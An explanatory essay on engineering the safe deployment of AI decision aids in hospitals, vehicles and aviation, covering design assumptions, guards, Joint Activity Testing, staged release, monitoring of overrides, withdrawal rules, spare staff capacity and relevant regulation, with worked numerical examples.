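In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe a system's surroundings, including the people who will work with it, and what the system has to achieve there. They look for circumstances that could cause harm, write safety requirements, and check that the requirements deal with every hazard. Then they specify how the system will work, verify that the finished product meets the requirements, and set out the argument that it is safe enough to use.

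According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure in verification. They trace the failures to the check on the requirements, and sometimes to earlier steps. Before the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s with the MCAS control software, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. This is good evidence for putting effort into the assumptions, but it comes from software whose workings engineers understood. With learned systems, the later steps are difficult too.

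For a sepsis alert like the one at Michigan, a list of design assumptions might begin like this:

| Assumption | What would break it | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fever often means a bacterial infection | An epidemic of a virus that causes fever | Number of alerts per patient |
| Doctors order antibiotics for the same reasons as in the training records | A new prescribing policy | Pharmacy orders |
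| Blood counts come back quickly | A backlog in the laboratory | Time from sample to result |
| Staff can respond to every alert | A surge in admissions | Alerts with no response |

Any list of design assumptions will have gaps. Hoffman and Woods (2005) point out that a person's knowledge of a field is always incomplete and somewhat simplified, and this includes the designers of new technology. Nurses and laboratory staff would probably add assumptions that the developers missed. Lay and Branlat, in *Noticing Brittleness, Designing for Resilience*, treat noticing brittleness as a learnable skill and describe a workshop for practising it in maintenance work.

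The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends that developers study how the collected data vary and separately work out what could vary where the system will operate. The dry-road braking data would look fine in the first study because the speeds vary widely, and only the second would show that the data leave out ice.

An assumption becomes part of a usable operational design domain when it has a limit that someone can check. A driver can check "no use below 3°C" with a thermometer, but "normal weather" is too vague to check. Bloomfield and Rushby describe guards, separate protection systems that enforce such limits. A nuclear plant's guard keeps pressure, temperature and flow within set bounds without needing detailed measurements of the core. A guard for the braking aid could compare wheel speed with the car's speed and override the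 model when the wheels slip.

Nuclear engineers have long used simple guards, but these protect only against departures from design assumptions that somebody thought to measure. Guards can also make people less careful. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift*, which adds a guard to a robot's controller, describes the guard as an extra layer and warns that operators may rely on it too much.

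### Joint Activity Testing

Before testing an aid, a deployer needs to know how well people do without it. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* describes a study at Unity Health Toronto in which doctors correctly predicted death in hospital or a need for intensive care less than a third of the time. The finding led to a prediction tool called ChartWATCH, set the standard the tool had to meet, and made doctors more willing to use it.

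Developers seldom test how people and AI systems work together. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the systems.

Morey, Rayo and Woods, who ran the nursing experiment, developed Joint Activity Testing to fill this gap. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe it as measuring the joint performance of people and machine as the challenge to them increases. In outline, a tester does the following:

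1. Choose a measure of performance and a measure of how challenging each case is.
2. Run the algorithm alone on past cases with known outcomes, and select some on which it is strong, some on which it is mediocre and some on which it is poor.
3. Ask people who do the job to judge these cases with the aid and without it, making sure that nobody sees the same case twice.
4. Plot joint performance against challenge, and report the results for strong, mediocre and poor advice separately.

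The reason for separate results is easiest to see with numbers. Take the midpoints of the ranges from the nursing experiment, a gain of 60 points for the most correct predictions and a loss of 108 for the most misleading ones, and suppose for the moment that every prediction is one or the other. If a share p of them are misleading, the average effect is

60 · (1 − p) − 108 · p

which is zero when p = 60/168, or about 36%. But a missed emergency may matter far more than a correct prediction does. If the hospital counts each point lost ten times, the aid breaks even at p = 60/1,140, or about 5%.

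| Share of misleading predictions | Average effect, losses counted once | Average effect, losses counted ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +57 | +37 |
| 5% | +52 | +3 |
| 10% | +43 | −54 |
| 20% | +26 | −168 |

These numbers are illustrative. The factor of ten is arbitrary, and the gains and losses come from the two extremes of one experiment. Many real predictions would fall between those extremes. If 30% of predictions made no difference, the break-even share without the extra weight would drop from 36% to 25% of all predictions.

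The same results can also produce a positive or negative average, depending on the mix of cases. Suppose mediocre advice has no effect. A test with equal numbers of strong, mediocre and poor cases gives an average of −16 points. In a hospital where 90% of cases are strong, 8% mediocre and 2% poor, the average is +52 points. A hospital that has the separate results for all three types of case can calculate the average for its own patients and recalculate it when its patients change.

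A deployer may not know the share of poor cases, especially for next year. The National Academies suggest a stricter standard for training a model: divide the task into scenarios, estimate the harm in each, and keep the risk below a set limit across a range of scenario frequencies. A deployer could judge an aid the same way. If it thinks that between 2% and 20% of predictions might mislead, it would look at the bottom row of the table. The Academies warn that demanding robustness from a single model can make it extremely conservative, so that it performs poorly.

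Morey, Rayo and Woods call joint testing the only reliable way at present to predict how well people and AI will perform together. The case for including people is strong, because testing the algorithm alone would have missed the losses in their experiment. There is less evidence for their particular method. *Joint Activity Testing*, from CSEL, the Ohio State laboratory that developed the method, reports applications in four domains by 2021. The researchers say in AI Frontiers that every test has revealed significant vulnerabilities. Knowing whether a system that passed went on to work well in service would be more informative.

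Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that offers the method for licensing, says it can predict performance beyond the test conditions. If joint performance is 90, 85 and 80 at three increasing levels of challenge, a straight line predicts 75 at the fourth. A brittle system might instead drop to 40, and a curve fitted to the easier cases would not predict that. The researchers accept that no test covers everything that can happen in use. They also concede that the method is slow and expensive and requires expertise, and they are writing software and a simplified guide for other testers.

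### Release in stages

Weidinger and colleagues note that drug trials begin with preclinical tests to limit the risk to patients, and that engineers test aircraft in simulation first. A hospital can similarly test a model before relying on it. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* recommends checking, before any live use, that a model still performs well on patients from other periods and places. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* discusses local validation, usability tests and trial deployments as part of choosing what to buy. The widely differing alert thresholds in the sepsis study are good evidence for validating locally.

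The model can then run silently, scoring current patients without showing staff the scores. This reveals a mismatch with the hospital's data at little risk, but it doesn't show how the scores would influence staff. To learn that, the hospital could let a few wards use the model while a specialist also reviews each case, as in the Thai eye-screening study, and then extend it to more wards.

A trial with no serious failures is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If 300 cases pass without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would require the hospital to run about 30,000 cases without a serious failure. Even then, the figure applies only to the conditions during the trial. A trial that ran from April to September, for example, would not cover flu season.

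Some assumptions fail only at full scale. During a blackout, Waymo's driverless taxis sent its remote workers more requests than they could answer, which a small fleet would not have done. Before each expansion, a deployer can have its staff practise with simulated requests at the rate that might arrive on a bad day with the larger system. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) describes companies that run critical digital services and accept small failures, even at important times, because each one shows how well people recognise and contain a problem. The companies review each failure soon afterwards without assigning blame. A hospital would have to learn mostly from simulated failures.

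### Monitoring inputs, outcomes and overrides

Once a system is in service, changes in its inputs are the quickest to detect. A clinic can see within days that its patients have become older or its images darker. But a concept shift, which is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes, may show only in the outcomes, and these can take months to arrive.

Outcomes can also mislead. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that a fall in prescribing may look like an improvement in safety when doctors are withholding treatment that patients need. It also notes that SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, two sets of reporting guidelines for clinical trials, emphasise software versions, dataset shift and the interaction between people and AI. A hospital needs the same details in its own records so that, if performance worsens, it can check whether the supplier recently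 updated the model.

Overrides, in which a person rejects the system's advice, look like a direct measure of human oversight. Yet their number can stay the same while oversight collapses. Suppose an aid is wrong in 5% of cases, and its users reject 60% of the wrong advice and 2% of the right advice. The override rate is

0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 4.9%

Conditions then change so that the aid is wrong in 15% of cases, and its users recognise only 20% of these less familiar errors:

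0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 4.7%

The override rate has hardly changed, but users now accept wrong advice in 12% of all cases, up from 2%. To notice this, the deployer has to check which overrides were correct and examine some of the advice that users accepted.

One way a hospital can detect a rise in an AI aid's error rate is to have someone who hasn't seen the aid's output review a random sample of cases each week. If the aid is normally wrong in 5% of cases, a sample of 100 will contain about five errors. If ten or more errors set off an alarm, chance alone would trigger it about once in 35 weeks. If the error rate doubled to 10%, the alarm would have a 55% chance of going off each week, so the hospital would usually notice within a few weeks. Larger samples would reveal the change sooner but take more of the reviewers' time.

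### Deciding in advance when to withdraw

*Artificial intelligence in mental health care* also recommends deciding in advance what will trigger retraining of a model. The same reasoning applies to deciding when to switch it off. Woods warns that organisations under pressure to produce can explain away evidence that their approach has stopped working, and he gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example. Managers find it harder to explain away a limit they agreed on beforehand.

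Michigan's committee took three to four weeks to stop the sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. A rule to suspend them if the share of patients with an alert doubled might have stopped them sooner. But such a rule would also switch off an accurate system when twice as many patients had sepsis. A better rule would start an urgent review of recent alerts and suspend the system unless the reviewers found it was still accurate.

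The plan also has to cover what people will do after an aid is withdrawn. If ten nurses monitor 400 patients with an aid, and each could monitor only 20 without it, a hospital that withdraws the aid needs ten more nurses or has to decide which 200 patients will go without monitoring. This is much easier to settle before the aid has to be withdrawn.

Handing work back to people also carries risks. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. When crews had difficulty managing the automation, control could pass to them late and abruptly. In some events, a system meant to deal with another system's failure misled the crew about what was wrong. Because the re-analysis covered only incidents and accidents, it can't show how often handovers go well, but it suggests that deployers should withdraw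 a system early enough for people to take over its work.

### Spare capacity and its price

Woods calls the opposite of brittleness "graceful extensibility", a system's ability to stretch its capacity when surprises challenge its boundaries. By "system" he means the whole organisation, including its people. After a disaster with many casualties, for example, an emergency department can call in staff, change its priorities and borrow space from other wards. He uses a separate term for this kind of adaptation because engineers also use "resilience" to mean the ability to absorb a wider range of expected disturbances.

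Woods describes three ways in which organisations lose this ability. They may run out of responses as a disturbance spreads, their departments may work at cross-purposes, or they may keep using methods that no longer suit the situation. The San Francisco backlog is an example of the first. He proposes measuring the danger by saturation, the point at which current demands use up all capacity to respond.

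Saturation can occur suddenly. In the simplest model of a queue, a team of remote workers that can answer 10 requests a minute takes an average of 1/(10 − r) minutes to deal with a request when r requests arrive per minute. At 5 requests a minute, the average is 12 seconds. At 9 it is a minute, and at 9.8 it is five minutes. Above 10, the queue keeps growing. A manager who sees an average response time of 12 seconds may conclude that half the workers are unnecessary, but dismissing them would leave no spare capacity.

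That manager is right, though, that keeping twice the staff an ordinary day requires is expensive. The benefit depends on how likely an emergency is, which nobody can estimate well. Woods observes that people elsewhere in an organisation easily overlook the need for such a reserve and cut it to meet production targets. Uber did much the same when it took the second employee out of its test cars. But reserve staff need not sit idle, because they can review past cases or do other work that they can drop in an emergency.

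People who rarely do a job by hand may be poor at it when the machine fails, as Bainbridge argued about control-room operators. Having staff work without the AI system on one shift in 20 would give them practice and lose about 5% of the system's benefit. Whether that is enough practice depends on how fast the skill fades, which a deployer could check by periodically testing staff without the system.

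The evidence for graceful extensibility comes mainly from case studies, many of which describe failures. After an organisation collapses, it is easy to say that it lacked the ability to stretch. Woods proposes measuring saturation beforehand, which makes the idea testable, but a low workload does not prove that staff will know what to do in a new situation.

*Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2017), a panel discussion on the design of such aids, began from three questions: how design affects people when a technology goes beyond its competence, what guidance exists for keeping the joint system robust when it does, and what research is still missing. The title implies that the technology will stay brittle. The aim is then to design the work so that people can cope when the technology fails, which makes the division of labour between person and machine part of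 the safety engineering. One such design is critiquing, in which a person does the analysis and a program checks it. Critiquing may also help with fading skill, because a technologist who does her own analysis every day needs no special practice for when the program is wrong.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act contains the broadest set of duties. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The version published by the European Commission adds that these people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. It also covers resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the surroundings, including those caused by interaction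 with people.

Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure joint performance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with requirements like those in Article 14. An inspector can check that a manual mentions automation bias, but finding out whether a nurse can detect unexpected performance requires watching her use the system on cases it gets wrong.

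The provider, the company that supplies the system, also has a duty to enable awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn nurses about the bias, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse has to watch.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Duties for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*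 (2026) adds that the Commission must specify which requirements may be limited for some of these products, so their final duties could be lighter.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the manufacturer of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the device's model and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This could help a hospital whose new scanner has made a model less accurate, because the manufacturer could retrain the model sooner. But testing the retrained model alone would not show how radiologists respond to it.

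The FDA's guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology recommends joint testing more directly, through studies in which doctors read images with and without the software. Such studies would still need to report results separately for the images the software gets wrong.

The voluntary standard ISO 21448 for road vehicles covers hazards that arise from foreseeable misuse, or when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation. The Tempe crash closely fits the second type, since the sensors detected the woman and the software behaved as designed. Developers who follow the standard search for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. They may include drivers in their tests, but the standard does not centre on comparing drivers' performance with and without the system.

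The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist crews or work alongside them. It calls for applicants to define the operational design domain and sets objectives for human factors, including how people and AI work together. This makes it closer to joint testing than a rule about the model's accuracy would be. However, it is guidance, and it does not prescribe reporting results separately for strong and poor advice, as Joint Activity Testing does.

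The National Academies find that governments have made meaningful progress on guidance, but the guidance cannot yet meet the stringent needs of safety-critical systems. They want manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, instead of leaving investigators to work out what went wrong after an accident. They also propose that groups submit their plans to deploy machine learning in such systems to independent review, as researchers do before experiments on people.

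### When a human backup adds little

The Academies also question the habit of relying on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes. In medical imaging, a doctor who receives AI advice remains responsible for the patient. But many other safety-critical fields expect engineers to assure compliance "without human intervention" and to demonstrate it before deployment, so a system that is safe only under human supervision would not meet their standard.

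There is a good case for full automation where a person has too little time to help. At 20 m/s, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to confirm an emergency stop adds 30 m to a stopping distance of 29 m on a dry road. Full automation can also make sense for routine judgements where the machine alone is more accurate than either the person or the two together, as happened when people guessed professions from short biographies. A reviewer who rarely catches an error and sometimes overrules a correct answer costs money and makes the results worse.

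But that comparison holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. With no person involved, the machine must also detect that conditions have changed and respond safely. The Academies report that methods for mathematically verifying neural networks work only on networks orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models, and that applying them to large language models is not feasible. Full automation is therefore easiest to defend where a simple guard can enforce the limits and the system can stop safely. Emergency braking on a known railway line may meet both conditions, but a driverless taxi that stops during a blackout may block a fire engine.
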